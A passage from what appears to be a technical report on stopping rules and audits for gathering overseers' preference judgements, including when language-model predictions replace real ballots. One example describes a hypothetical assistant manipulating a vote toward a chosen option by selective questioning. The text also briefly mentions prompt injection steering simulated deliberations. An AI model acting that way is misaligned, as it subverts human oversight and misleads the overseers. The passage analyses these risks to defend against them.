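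A Bayesian rule can make the same mistake while satisfying its own stopping condition. Suppose the model gives C a 2% chance of being the best and divides the rest equally between A and B. With an accuracy of 0.7, A's posterior passes 95% once A leads B by five, without any questions about C. If C is the best in a third of such cases, the project will be wrong in at least a third of them.

Expected information gain may not correct this neglect, because it uses the same probabilities. If C is either the best of the three or the worst, a first question about A and C has an expected gain of about 0.01 bits, roughly a twelfth of that from a question about A and B. If the model gives C no chance, a question about C provides no information about which policy is best. For example, in the 11 cases where the robot never considered the owner's real preference, questions about the other candidates could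 not lead it to do so.

Rules such as LUCB avoid the problem because an option nobody has asked about keeps the widest possible interval, which prevents the rule from stopping.

*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* instead starts with a set of comparisons that links all the options, directly or through others. If A is three times as good as B, and B is twice as good as C, then A should be six times as good as C. This estimate combines the errors of two comparisons, so its variance is twice that of a direct comparison. Adding a direct comparison of A and C reduces the variance by two thirds. But the indirect estimate assumes that the ratios are consistent, and a group's preferences may not be, since majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

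### Choosing questions with the wrong model

Even with every option included, a model can choose questions that hide its mistakes. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a straight line fitted to a curve. The line may fit one part of the range well and still be badly wrong elsewhere.

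The same idea applies to comparing policies. Suppose prompt difficulty x is spread evenly from 0 to 1. People rate policy A's outputs x² on average and policy B's 0.4 on every prompt. A's true average is 0.33, so B is better. The model wrongly assumes that A's rating is βx, a straight line through zero, and chooses the questions that reveal the most about β. These are always at x = 1, where a change in β affects the predicted rating most. People rate A at 1 there, so the model estimates β as 1 and A's average as 0.5, which puts A ahead. With random prompts, it would have estimated β as 0.75 and A's average as 0.375, which leaves B ahead.

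More answers at x = 1 only make the wrong estimate more precise. Sloman and colleagues point out that the most informative questions for this kind of linear model don't depend on the answers, so a surprising answer would not change later questions. They found more bias the further the assumed model was from the truth, and less bias when the assumed noise in the answers was higher. The same pattern appeared in a simulated experiment on learning preferences.

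Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, separate the resulting error into three parts: the error that the best version of the wrong model would still make, the error from limited data, and a part that depends on how these two combine, since they can add up or partly cancel. They choose questions that are informative, resemble the questions that matter later, and push the estimate against the model's built-in error. In their experiments, this worked better than choosing questions for information, resemblance or both.

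Their upper limit on the error grows with the largest ratio between how often a kind of question matters and how often the model asks it. The analysis requires every possible question to have some chance of being selected. A project can ensure this by drawing a fixed share of its questions at random from the full set. If that share is 20%, no kind of question can be underrepresented by more than a factor of five. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, also suggests bringing back some randomness to protect against wrong models.

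Random questions help only if the analysis uses them properly. In the example with difficulty x, suppose a fifth of the questions are random and the project fits the same straight line to all the answers. A's predicted average falls only from 0.5 to 0.49, and more than 92% of the questions would have to be random before B came out ahead. However, the plain average of the random answers is 0.33, and calculating it doesn't require fitting a line. The project can also use all the answers by applying the selection weights described earlier.

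Another remedy is to make the Bayesian update more cautious. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) applies a modified form of Bayes' rule to designs with outliers or wrong assumptions about noise. A simple version raises each answer's probability to a power below one, so that every answer counts for less. If the model supplies an accuracy of 0.9, a power of one half means that questioning stops at a lead of three instead of two, and the error at a true accuracy of 0.7 falls from 15.5% to 7.3%. That is still above 5%, and the project can't choose the right power without knowing how overconfident the model is.

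*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) criticises earlier methods of this kind as ad hoc and instead treats the choice of questions as a worst-case decision problem.

A project can avoid relying on the model's confidence by using the model's probabilities only to choose questions. It then stops according to an anytime-valid rule that assumes nothing about the model's accuracy, uses weights to correct for how the questions were selected, and requires every option to be tested. If the model's probabilities are poor, the project asks less useful questions and needs more answers, but the chance of a wrong announcement stays below δ.

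## What happens to voting rules that stop once the winner is settled?

A voting rule that stops once the missing ballots can no longer change the winner cannot pick the wrong winner if every ballot counted is real. A project can stop much sooner by adding a language model's predictions to the count, but adding even one removes this guarantee.

### Possible and necessary winners

Konczak and Lang, in *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences*, consider every way the missing preferences could turn out. A possible winner wins in at least one of these cases, and a necessary winner wins in all of them. As more people vote, the set of possible winners can only shrink, and a necessary winner stays one.

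Suppose nine overseers each vote for one of three policies, and the policy with the most votes wins. Six have voted so far, four for A and two for B. B can still win by 5 to 4 if the other three overseers all choose it, so A and B are both possible winners. C can get at most three votes, so it cannot win. If the seventh overseer votes for A, then A has five votes and B can reach only four. A is now a necessary winner, and the project can stop with two ballots missing.

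In elections of this kind, an option is certain to win outright once its lead over the strongest rival exceeds the number of missing ballots. Lang points out in *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge* that this condition assumes a fixed set of voters. If a project could keep adding simulated overseers, there would always be enough missing ballots to change the result.

Under more complicated voting rules, it can be hard to tell whether the winner is settled. The single transferable vote, for example, repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and passes its votes to the next choice on each ballot. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that checking for a settled winner under this rule is NP-complete, even with only one ballot missing, so no known method is fast in every case. Walsh (2008), in *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation*, shows that the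 difficulty can also depend on how a project asks for preferences. In knockout tournaments where some votes count for more than others, the check is easy if each person ranks all the options or none, but it becomes hard with four or more options if people answer separate comparisons. A project with a handful of options and equal votes doesn't face this problem.

A project may have to decide before any option is a necessary winner. Lu and Boutilier, in *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols*, suggest choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most its score could fall short of the winner's once the missing ballots are counted. With six of the nine ballots in, A's maximum regret is 5 − 4 = 1, B's is 7 − 2 = 5 and C's is 7 − 0 = 7, so this method selects A. An option with a maximum regret of zero will at least tie for first place.

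The option with the smallest maximum regret may be one that can't win. In an example based on Lu and Boutilier's, 41 overseers each approve two options. Ten approve A and B, and ten approve B and C. The project knows only that each of the other 21 rejects B and approves at least one of A and C. B can't win, because it has exactly 20 approvals and either A or C must have at least 21. But B has the smallest maximum regret, because it can trail the winner by at most 11 approvals, while A and C could each trail by 21. Lu and Boutilier see no problem with choosing B, which they consider a safe compromise.

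### What one predicted ballot changes

A necessary winner is logically guaranteed to win under every possible set of missing ballots, however unlikely, but the guarantee assumes that every recorded ballot is accurate.

Suppose six of the nine overseers have voted, A leads B by 4 to 2, and a model predicts that the seventh would choose A. If the project records this prediction as a ballot, A has five votes and the voting stops. But if the seventh overseer and the last two all prefer B, B should have won by 5 to 4. When a prediction counts as a ballot, the stopping rule guarantees the correct winner only if the prediction is right.

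The project can still estimate the risk. If the seventh overseer prefers B with probability 0.15, and each of the last two independently prefers B with probability 0.5, the result is wrong with probability 0.15 × 0.25, or about 4%. That may be acceptable, but the calculation relies on assumptions about the model and the missing voters that the original rule didn't require.

A wrong ballot also does more damage than a missing one. If a missing ballot goes to B, A's lead falls by one. If a ballot recorded for A should have gone to B, A loses a vote and B gains one, so the lead falls by two. Suppose A leads by M votes, at most e of the counted ballots are wrong, and u ballots are missing. A is certain to win if

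M > 2e + u.

With the predicted ballot included, A leads by three votes, but one ballot may be wrong and two are missing. Correcting the wrong ballot could reduce A's lead by two, and the missing ballots could reduce it by another two. Since that total of four exceeds A's lead, the project should keep asking.

The same condition applies to mistakes in human ballots. With 100 overseers and two options, the rule stops as soon as A has 51 votes. If one of those 51 people chose A by mistake, or because of a model's draft, the overseers' actual preferences could be tied.

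### A hundred overseers

Suppose a project has 100 overseers and two options, A and B. It asks 40 of the overseers, who split 24 to 16 in favour of A. A leads by only eight with 60 ballots missing, so either option could still win. A model then predicts that the other 60 would split 36 to 24 in favour of A. If the project counts these predictions as ballots, A appears to have won 60 to 40.

Correcting a wrong prediction for A reduces A's lead, and correcting one for B increases it. If wrong predictions for A outnumber those for B by ten, the corrected vote is tied. If the difference is eleven, B wins.

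This is unlikely if the errors are independent. Suppose each prediction is wrong with probability 0.2. On average, 7.2 of the 36 predictions for A and 4.8 of the 24 for B are wrong, so A loses a net 2.4 votes. The standard deviation of this net loss is

√(60 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 3.1.

A net loss of ten or more has a probability of about 1.2%, and B wins outright about 0.5% of the time.

But a model with the same 80% accuracy can produce the wrong winner if its errors all favour one side. If it wrongly assigns 12 of the 60 overseers to A and makes no other errors, B has actually won 52 to 48. Since models tend to repeat the same mistakes, as the simulated annotators did, a project can't rely on the 1.2% figure without evidence that the errors are independent.

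### How large a margin is safe

Once every overseer has either a real or a predicted ballot, u is zero and A is safe if M > 2e. If at most 20% of the 60 predictions are wrong, e is 12 and the lead must exceed 24. A therefore needs to lead by at least 63 to 37, so 60 to 40 isn't enough. In general, A needs at least 51 + e votes.

| Largest possible error rate | Wrong predictions out of 60 | Smallest safe result |
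|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 57–43 |
| 15% | 9 | 60–40 |
| 20% | 12 | 63–37 |
| 30% | 18 | 69–31 |
| 40% | 24 | 75–25 |

The project can also replace some predictions with real answers. If the combined total stays at 60 to 40 and at most 20% of the remaining predictions are wrong, it needs real answers from 51 people to confirm that A wins. Without the model, it would have to ask about 84 people on average, in random order, before A had 51 real votes. A reliable limit on the model's errors would therefore save about 33 answers.

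Such a limit is hard to establish. Suppose the project chose the first 40 overseers at random, had the model predict their answers in advance, and found eight errors, a rate of 20%. With 95% confidence, the project could say only that at most 22 of the other 60 predictions are wrong. A would then need 73 votes, and the result would still carry a 5% risk. This calculation also ignores the direction of the eight errors. The corrected averages used in prediction-powered inference account for it, so they make better use of the same answers.

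If the project can't quite guarantee that A has won, it can still use regret to show that choosing A is at worst a narrow mistake. With at most 12 wrong predictions, A could lose by 52 to 48, so its maximum regret is four votes. B could lose by 72 to 28, so its maximum regret is 44 votes.

Lang describes a related idea called a robust winner. Each voter has a known default ranking, and their real ranking may differ from it by a limited number of swaps between neighbouring options. A robust winner wins whatever the real rankings are, within that limit. This idea could suit predicted rankings of many options, where a model might get everyone's order roughly right. It doesn't help with two options, because a single swap reverses the ballot. In that case, the project needs a limit on how many people the model gets wrong.

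### Stopping after a random sample

A project could instead leave the model out and count a random sample of real ballots. Bhattacharyya and Dey (2018), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, calculate how large the sample must be to find the winner with probability at least 1 − δ. The required size depends on the margin of victory, which is the smallest number of ballots that would have to change to produce a different winner.

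Under any voting rule, correcting wrongly predicted ballots can't change the winner if there are fewer of them than the margin of victory. The margin has to be calculated for the rule in use, because under a rule with several rounds, a few ballots may decide an early elimination even if the final lead is large.

For two options, let ε be the margin of victory as a share of all voters, so a 60–40 split has an ε of about 0.1. A standard bound gives a sufficient sample size of

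ln(1/δ)/(2ε²).

At δ = 0.05, the bound is about 150 people for a 60–40 split, 600 for 55–45 and 15,000 for 51–49. It is the same for an electorate of a hundred thousand or a hundred million. Bhattacharyya and Dey prove that when each person votes for one option, the required sample doesn't have to grow with the number of options either. For several other rules, including those that give points for each place in a ranking, it grows only with the logarithm of that number.

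With only 100 overseers, a smaller sample is enough because it includes a large part of the group. If the true split is 60–40, the majority of 41 randomly chosen people is wrong less than 5% of the time. If the true split is 51–49, it is wrong about 43% of the time. The sampling rule therefore guarantees a low error rate only if the project can assume a minimum margin. Without one, a single ballot might decide the election, so the project would have to count them all.

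Researchers seldom know the margin beforehand. They might estimate it from the model's predictions, but if the model predicts 60–40 when the split is 51–49, the sample will be far too small. An anytime-valid rule doesn't require an assumed margin, because researchers keep collecting answers until the winner is clear enough.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Whoever chooses the questions can sometimes determine the winner, even if every ballot is genuine. *Manipulative Elicitation* (Dey, 2017) shows this for projects that choose the option with the smallest maximum regret.

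In one example, 99 of 100 overseers rank the options X, W, Y, and one ranks them W, X, Y. The option with the most first places wins, so X should win by 99 to 1. An assistant steering the result toward W asks the 99 only whether they prefer W to Y, and all of them truthfully say yes. It asks the last overseer for a full ranking.

The project knows that W has one first place and Y has none. It doesn't know how the 99 rank X, so either X or W could be their favourite. If it chooses W, at worst X has the other 99 first places, for a regret of 99 − 1 = 98. If it chooses X, at worst W has all 100, for a regret of 100. The project therefore chooses W, although 99% of the overseers prefer X to W.

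A rule that stops only once there is a necessary winner would avoid this mistake. X could still win, so the questions would continue. The manipulation works because the project announces a result while the maximum regret is still very large.

Dey proves that for most common voting rules, it is easy to work out whether a chosen option can be made to win this way. As a defence, he proposes requiring a minimum number of ballots to compare each pair of options. In the example, if two of the 99 also had to compare X with W, the project would know that X had at least two first places and W at most 98. X's maximum regret would fall to 96, below W's 98, and X would win.

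With such minimums in place, finding a successful manipulation becomes NP-complete. This makes manipulation harder to plan in general, but it doesn't rule it out in a particular election, especially a small one. A language model that chooses the questions could cause the same failure by asking too little about an option, even if no one is trying to manipulate the result.

### How well models stand in for voters

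The safe margins above depend on how often models are wrong about real people, and in which direction. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, measured this with data from an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which 267 people made 8,719 choices between pairs of policy proposals. This task is much like the comparisons that overseers make. The researchers trained six language models on half of the participants and had them predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political orientation.

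The four most accurate models predicted between 69% and 77% of the choices correctly. With the same accuracy on the 60 missing ballots, a model would get between 14 and 18 wrong, and A would need between 65 and 69 votes to be safe. In some cases, a model gave consistent answers less than 70% of the time when the two proposals swapped places. All six models were also better at predicting the choices of liberals than conservatives, and of people with a college education than people without one.

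The predictions were more useful for estimating the group's overall preferences. Gudiño and colleagues calculated how often each proposal won its comparisons in a small sample, then checked how closely these win rates matched those of all 267 participants. With a sample of 5%, the real answers explained about 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding predicted choices raised this to about 75%. With a sample of 25%, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. Predictions can give a project with very few answers a much better estimate of what people want, but a good overall match doesn't show which of two close proposals is ahead. These models are now old, and newer ones may predict better.

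Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, repeats these results and extends the approach to political parties in Switzerland. He builds a simulated lawmaker from each member's legislative record, has those from the same party deliberate, and examines whether their joint statements cover more of the members' views than the party's official communications do. This doesn't test predicted ballots, though it may be useful for exploring opinions within a party. He also studies how prompt injection, which is text written to change a model's behaviour, could push such deliberations towards a chosen view.

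The most direct evidence on the direction of prediction errors comes from Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model short profiles of voters in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 US presidential elections, and had the models predict whether each person voted for the Democrat or the Republican. For 2020, both models were right about 85% of the time, but their overall vote shares were off by only 3.1 and 1.4 percentage points because most of the individual errors cancelled out.

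The errors cancelled out much less within particular groups. Claude put the Democratic share 10.6 points too low among men in 2020, and 10.8 points too low among people with at most a high school education. Both models put it about 14 points too high among Native American voters, although that group had only 89 members. In all three elections, Claude's gap between men and women was about three times the actual gap.

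These figures help show how realistic the reversal in the 100-overseer example is. An overall error of 3.1 points on 60 predictions is a net error of about two votes, which hardly matters. If all 60 missing overseers belonged to a group with an error of 10.8 points, the net error would be about 6.5 votes, which could overturn a lead of 12 but not the example's lead of 20. Overturning that lead requires a net error of more than 18 points, larger than most of the group errors that Qi and colleagues found. But when they added an instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community, it raised Claude's error for Native American voters in 2020 from 12.4 to 25.8 points.

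A project therefore has to consider which overseers haven't answered as well as how accurate the model is. If they are mostly of one kind, the model's errors in predicting their answers are more likely to be in the same direction. Qi and colleagues studied only people who had voted for one of the two main candidates, so their results don't show how well the models would predict nonvoters. American presidential elections are also among the most discussed events in the models' training data, so predictions about new AI policies could be worse.

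When Qi and colleagues removed gender from the profile, the largest error for either gender fell by 42% for Claude and 22% for Llama. But removing race raised the average error across racial groups by more than 40% for both models. Accuracy barely changed in any of these cases, so checking only accuracy would miss these effects.

Running the model several times and taking the majority answer for each overseer doesn't solve the problem, and can make it worse. Suppose a model gives each of the 60 missing overseers a 52% chance of preferring A, when the right figure is 48%. A single run gives A about 31 votes instead of 29. But with enough runs, the majority answer for every overseer is A, so A gets all 60 votes. Averaging the runs instead of taking majorities keeps A's share at 52%.

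The magnification was small in practice. The two ways of combining runs differed by at most 1.5 percentage points for any group, because Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. For the same reason, averaging couldn't correct Claude's errors.

Ignoring absent voters can also distort the result, because they may differ from those who take part. Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, simulated a group that votes repeatedly, with some members missing each time. They trained a delegate for each member to vote when that person was absent. Absences made the results less fair, for example by leaving some people on the losing side for longer. With the delegates, fairness over the whole series was usually not significantly different from fairness under full participation. But a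 series of decisions can be fair overall even if some individual winners are wrong, so this result doesn't justify stopping a single vote early.

### Using predictions to decide whom to ask

Predictions can reduce the number of human answers a project needs without weakening the guarantee, if the project uses them only to decide whom to ask next. Conitzer and Sandholm suggested this long before language models, using what they called "suspicions" about how people will vote. Someone who knows which voters support the eventual winner can settle the election by asking enough of them.

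In the 100-overseer example, A has 24 real votes and needs 27 more to win. Suppose the model is wrong about 20% of the people it assigned to each option. Then about 29 of the 36 predicted A supporters and five of the 24 predicted B supporters prefer A. If the project asks the predicted A supporters first, it needs about 33 more answers on average, or 73 in total. If it asks people in random order, it needs about 87. The rule still counts only real ballots, so A is certain to win when the project stops asking.

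If the model's errors all favor A, B actually wins 52 to 48. The project would ask all 36 predicted A supporters, find that 12 of them prefer B, and then continue with the other voters. It would need 99 answers to settle the election, but it would announce the right winner.

The ballots collected this way don't show how popular each option is. When the project stops after 73 answers, 51 of them (70%) are for A, although only 58% of all overseers prefer it. To report the level of support as well, the project has to ask some people at random.

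With three or more options, the order of questions can also influence how people vote. Conitzer and Sandholm warn that being asked for a vote may reveal something about earlier votes. An overseer who knows that the project stops once the winner is settled can tell, when asked, that the result is still open. They might then vote for an acceptable option with a better chance instead of their favourite. Conitzer and Sandholm show how to prevent this by restricting how a project collects votes, but the restrictions also mean that it can skip fewer questions.

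## Which audits can show that the assumptions have failed?

Most of these failures are not visible in the answers that a stopping rule counts. Answers anchored on a model's draft look like real agreement, and one model's mistake, repeated a hundred times, looks like a hundred separate votes. To detect them, a project has to collect extra answers under different conditions and compare them with the usual ones.

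| Assumption | Audit | Sign of failure | Rough number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts don't change people's answers | Withhold the draft from some people at random | People match the draft more often when they see it | 336 per group for a ten-point shift from 70% |
| Drafts don't change people's answers | Show opposite drafts to different people | Each group leans towards its own draft | 20 per group if the adoption probability is 0.4 |
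| Errors are independent | Compare errors on questions with clean answers | Respondents are wrong together too often | 100 questions for strong correlation, 500 for weak |
| Noise is fixed | Ask again, and compare easy questions with hard ones | Answers agree less on hard questions | 60 repeated questions per group for accuracies of 0.85 and 0.55 |
| Answers match the overseers' preferences | Track human-minus-model differences by topic, group and date | The difference varies or drifts | 350 per segment for a ten-point change |

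Stopping guarantees also assume that nobody uses an answer to decide whether to ask for it. A project can check this from its records if it logs every question before the answer arrives and keeps every answer.

The number 336 comes from a standard approximation. To detect a change of d in a share near p, each group needs about

16 × p(1 − p)/d² = 16 × 0.7 × 0.3/0.1² = 336

answers. The test then has a 5% chance of reporting a shift that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of ten points. Detecting a five-point shift takes four times as many answers.

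This calculation treats the answers as independent. Suppose ten people answer each question, with a correlation of 0.1 between their answers. If the project shows the draft to all ten or to none of them, it needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many answers, or about 640 per group. It can avoid most of this increase by deciding separately for each person whether to show the draft.

### Withholding drafts

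To measure anchoring, a project prepares a draft for every question but hides it from some respondents at random. It then compares how often each group's answers match the draft. If a share m of answers match a hidden draft, then under the earlier anchoring model a share a + (1 − a)m will match a visible one, an increase of a(1 − m).

If people are right 70% of the time alone and drafts are right on 80% of questions, m is 0.62. With an a of 0.4, the share of matches rises from 62% to 77%, and the project needs about 140 answers per group to detect the difference. Accuracy rises only from 70% to 74%, so the project would need about 2,000 answers per group to detect that change, and would probably interpret it as an improvement.

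Showing some people a draft for A and others a draft for B is even more sensitive. Suppose a share a of people follow whichever draft they see, and a share p of the rest choose A, as they would without a draft. Then a + (1 − a)p choose A after a draft for A, and (1 − a)p choose it after a draft for B. The difference is exactly a, whatever p is. But some people then see a case for the worse option, and a model that has to argue for it may be less persuasive than usual. The project also can't count these answers towards its result.

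To keep showing drafts to most people, a project can withhold them for one answer in ten. It then needs about 190 answers without a draft and 1,700 with one to match the precision of two groups of 336 answers. The project can also use the answers without a draft to correct the model's predictions, because no draft influenced them.

A test with 336 answers per group misses a ten-point shift one time in five, so drafts may still do harm even if the test finds no significant shift. It's better to decide beforehand how large a shift would be tolerable and check whether the confidence interval excludes anything larger. With groups of this size, the interval extends about seven points on either side of the measured shift.

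### Agreement among people who share a draft

Many projects judge the quality of their data by how often annotators agree, but agreement can rise while errors increase. Two overseers who are each independently right 70% of the time agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of questions. If both see the same draft, which is right 80% of the time, and each adopts its answer with probability a = 0.4, they agree on 67%. The error rate of the lead-of-four rule, which stops once one answer is four votes ahead, rises from about 3% to 16%.

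Correcting agreement for chance doesn't help. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. When the project assigns the names A and B at random, chance disagreement is 50%, and alpha still rises from 0.16 without drafts to 0.33 with them.

Overseers with no preference can agree with each other as often as overseers with a real one. With the same a, each matches a shared draft 70% of the time, so any two agree 58% of the time, the same rate as the unaided overseers. High agreement is evidence of a common cause, which may be the right answer or the draft. To tell which, a project needs people who haven't seen the draft.

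### Shared errors and uneven noise

To test independence, a project needs questions with a trustworthy answer, either a checkable fact or the majority view among many people outside the tested panel who answered without help. If the panel's own majority were the answer key, any mistake the whole panel shared would count as correct.

The project can then count how often several respondents are all wrong on the same question. Three independent respondents who are each wrong 30% of the time should all be wrong on about 3 questions in 100. The simulated annotators with a shared leaning, described earlier, would all be wrong on about 18. The shared draft is harder to detect because the excess is smaller. Three people who see it are all wrong on about 22 questions in 500, compared with 9 if their errors were independent.

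People can make the same mistakes because a draft anchors them or because some questions are hard for everyone. A project can separate the two effects by comparing how often people make the same mistakes with and without drafts on the same questions.

A project can test whether noise is fixed by asking two people the same questions and comparing how often they agree on easy and hard ones. They agree 75% of the time if each has an accuracy of 0.85, and 51% of the time if each has an accuracy of 0.55. The project should classify questions as easy or hard using other information, such as earlier votes, because sorting them by the answers under test would itself create a difference.

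Asking the same person the same question again can show whether answers vary because of momentary slips or because of firm differences between people. One person's two answers agree much more often than answers from two different people if the differences are firm, but no more often if the variation comes from slips.

Noise may also change with annotators' working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose an audit for annotators whose judgement shifts under stress in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They suspect that sustained distress makes people prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If 20% of answers come from people under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing such a reply by 15 points, the overall share of answers favouring such replies rises by three points.

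In the example, 1,000 annotators are in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, so their answers give about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation doesn't change the three-point shift but makes it much harder to measure. Even with independent answers, detecting a shift of that size from 50% would take about 4,400 answers per group.

Projects rarely record an annotator's state, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest using indirect signs, such as the share of the person's recent prompts that were distressing, the length of the session and the gaps between answers. If preferences still drift along with these signs after controlling for topic, model version and changes in the instructions, the hypothesis becomes more plausible.

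This is still a proposal. The numbers are illustrative, nobody has measured the correlation among such annotators, and most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation rather than preference ranking. A project that sets its own schedule could run a stronger test by randomising when people see distressing material, because drift over time might have many other causes.

### Differences by topic, group and date

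The election predictions showed that a model can have a small overall error but large errors for particular groups, and the same can happen with topics. A project should therefore calculate the average human-minus-model difference separately for each topic, group of overseers and period.

An audit can check a random sample within each segment. Choi and colleagues show that weighting each segment's result by its size gives a valid overall estimate, even if the segments are based on a model's unreliable confidence scores. In their simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on exam questions, estimates from 200 checks were typically off by 2.5 percentage points when larger segments received proportionally more checks, and by 4.6 points when every segment received the same number. Equal numbers are still useful for finding a problem in a small segment, so a project has to decide whether that matters more than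 a precise overall estimate.

Choosing segments well can greatly reduce the number of human checks an audit needs. In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues estimated how closely models agree with people about whether documents are relevant to a search. Dividing the judgements by the model's label worked better than dividing them by its confidence, and reduced human checks by up to 85%.

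One audit procedure adds checks one at a time until the margin of error falls below five points, which is itself a stopping rule. If the first few checks find no errors, an ordinary confidence interval can have zero width, and the audit would stop too early. An audit of this kind therefore needs a minimum sample size or a confidence sequence.

Searching many segments also produces false alarms. If a project tests twenty unaffected topics at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent problem. It can divide the 5% among the topics, as with separate comparisons, but the audit then needs more answers to detect a real difference.

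### Can a model take an annotator's place?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for projects that want to replace people with a model. At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the model and that person each agree with the rest.

For each item, the project calculates the share of the remaining people who chose the model's label and the share who chose the excluded person's. The higher share wins, and a tie counts as a win for both. Let ρ_f be the proportion of items on which the model wins and ρ_h the proportion on which the person wins. The model beats that person if a statistical test supports

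ρ_f > ρ_h − ε,

where ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for comparisons with crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. After a correction for testing several people, the model passes if it beats at least half of them.

On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed. None passed on MT-Bench, where annotators chose the better of two chatbot conversations. Of the ten tasks, this one is the most like an overseer's comparison.

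A model can pass the test even if its errors aren't independent, because the test uses only one model answer per item. The simulated annotators with a shared leaning are right 70% of the time, like the overseers, so each has the same chance of passing as another overseer. But if a project asks a hundred of them and applies the lead-of-four rule, it gets the wrong result on 25% of questions. Passing supports replacing one annotator with one model answer, but not replacing a whole panel with many answers from that model.

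The test also rewards a model for sharing people's mistakes. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible model under their scoring always gives the majority's label, even when the majority is wrong.

The human answers must be free of the model's influence, or even a useless model can pass. Suppose three people are each right 70% of the time, and the model chooses between two options by tossing a coin. If the people answer without seeing the model's answers, ρ_f is eight percentage points below ρ_h. If they see the model's answers first and each adopt them with probability 0.4, ρ_f is nine points above ρ_h.

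Clean answers aren't enough if the cost allowance is too generous. The coin's eight-point deficit is within the ten-point allowance for crowdworkers, so with several thousand items the coin would pass on clean answers too. Calderon and colleagues advise a smaller allowance when agreement between annotators is low.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version that works even if different people label different items. It replaces one human answer per item with the model's and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, falls too far. By default, disagreement may grow by at most 10%. With the default prompting method, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset.

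On an image dataset with known answers, eight of the nine model and prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as the average annotator passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1. They also state that the test can't detect errors the model shares with people.

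Testing each group of annotators separately can reveal a mismatch. When Omar and colleagues pooled all the annotators, four models passed on a set of judgements about the safety of chatbot conversations. Only one still passed when the researchers required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

In most of the 71 passes, agreement rose after the model replaced a person. The model may have captured what people share, or it may have hidden real differences between them. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test, which a model fails if it changes agreement too much in either direction. The model it tested passed on film ratings but failed on judging the truth of political statements. This test still uses one model answer per item, so it can't show that errors are independent either.

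### Choosing which verdicts people check

*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for finding the verdicts on which a model and people disagree. The method estimates the probability that a person would agree with each of the model's comparisons. It starts from a small set that people have checked, applies what it learns to similar comparisons, and sends uncertain ones to people. The cycle repeats until the estimates settle.

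Unlike the rater-state proposal, AURA has experimental evidence. On 2,949 comparisons of answers to coding questions, it used about 101 human checks to raise GPT-5.4's agreement with people from 63.9% to 67.2%, a gain of about 97 verdicts. Simpler methods with 590 human checks made GPT-5.4's verdicts slightly worse. For a much weaker Qwen model, AURA raised agreement from 53.7% to 77.7% with about 279 checks, although results varied by almost ten points between runs.

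The evidence shows that AURA can improve a set of verdicts, but AURA doesn't provide a δ-correct stopping rule. The main theorems prove that the estimates converge under certain assumptions, but estimates can converge on wrong answers. If AURA assigns high confidence to a group of shared mistakes, it may never send them to a person.

A random audit alongside AURA would cover those cases, and it might lower agreement only slightly. When Zhang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreement reached 66.9% in one test when they used AURA to choose which comparisons to check, and 66.4% when they chose them at random.

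### How election auditors handle unreliable records

Election officials often rely on machines to count votes, and checking every paper ballot by hand is expensive. Risk-limiting election audits are a precedent for many of the ideas in this section. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) traces these audits to work by the statistician Philip Stark in 2008.

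*Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) defines a risk-limiting audit as a procedure that has a known minimum chance of correcting a wrong outcome and never changes a correct one. The risk limit is the maximum chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong outcome. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) gives 5% as an example.

In a comparison audit, the machine's record of each ballot serves as a prediction. The voting system must commit to these records before the auditors choose any ballots. The auditors then draw ballots at random and compare each one with its record.

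Suppose A beat B by 5,500 votes to 4,500 in the machine count. If A didn't really win, the machine must have misread at least 500 ballots, or 5% of them. The chance that 59 random ballots include no misread ones is then at most 0.95^59, or 4.8%. The auditors can plan to confirm the result if all 59 match the machine's readings and count every ballot by hand if any don't. By the same calculation, if 59 randomly checked decisions contain no errors, the failure rate is below 5% with 95% confidence.

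Counting everything after a single mismatch would be wasteful, so auditors usually keep sampling. *RiLACS* (2021) bases these audits on confidence sequences, which allow them to stop at any time. For each ballot, let d be the machine's reading minus the auditors', with 1 for a vote for A and 0 for a vote for B. The auditors calculate

x = (1 − d)/(2 − v),

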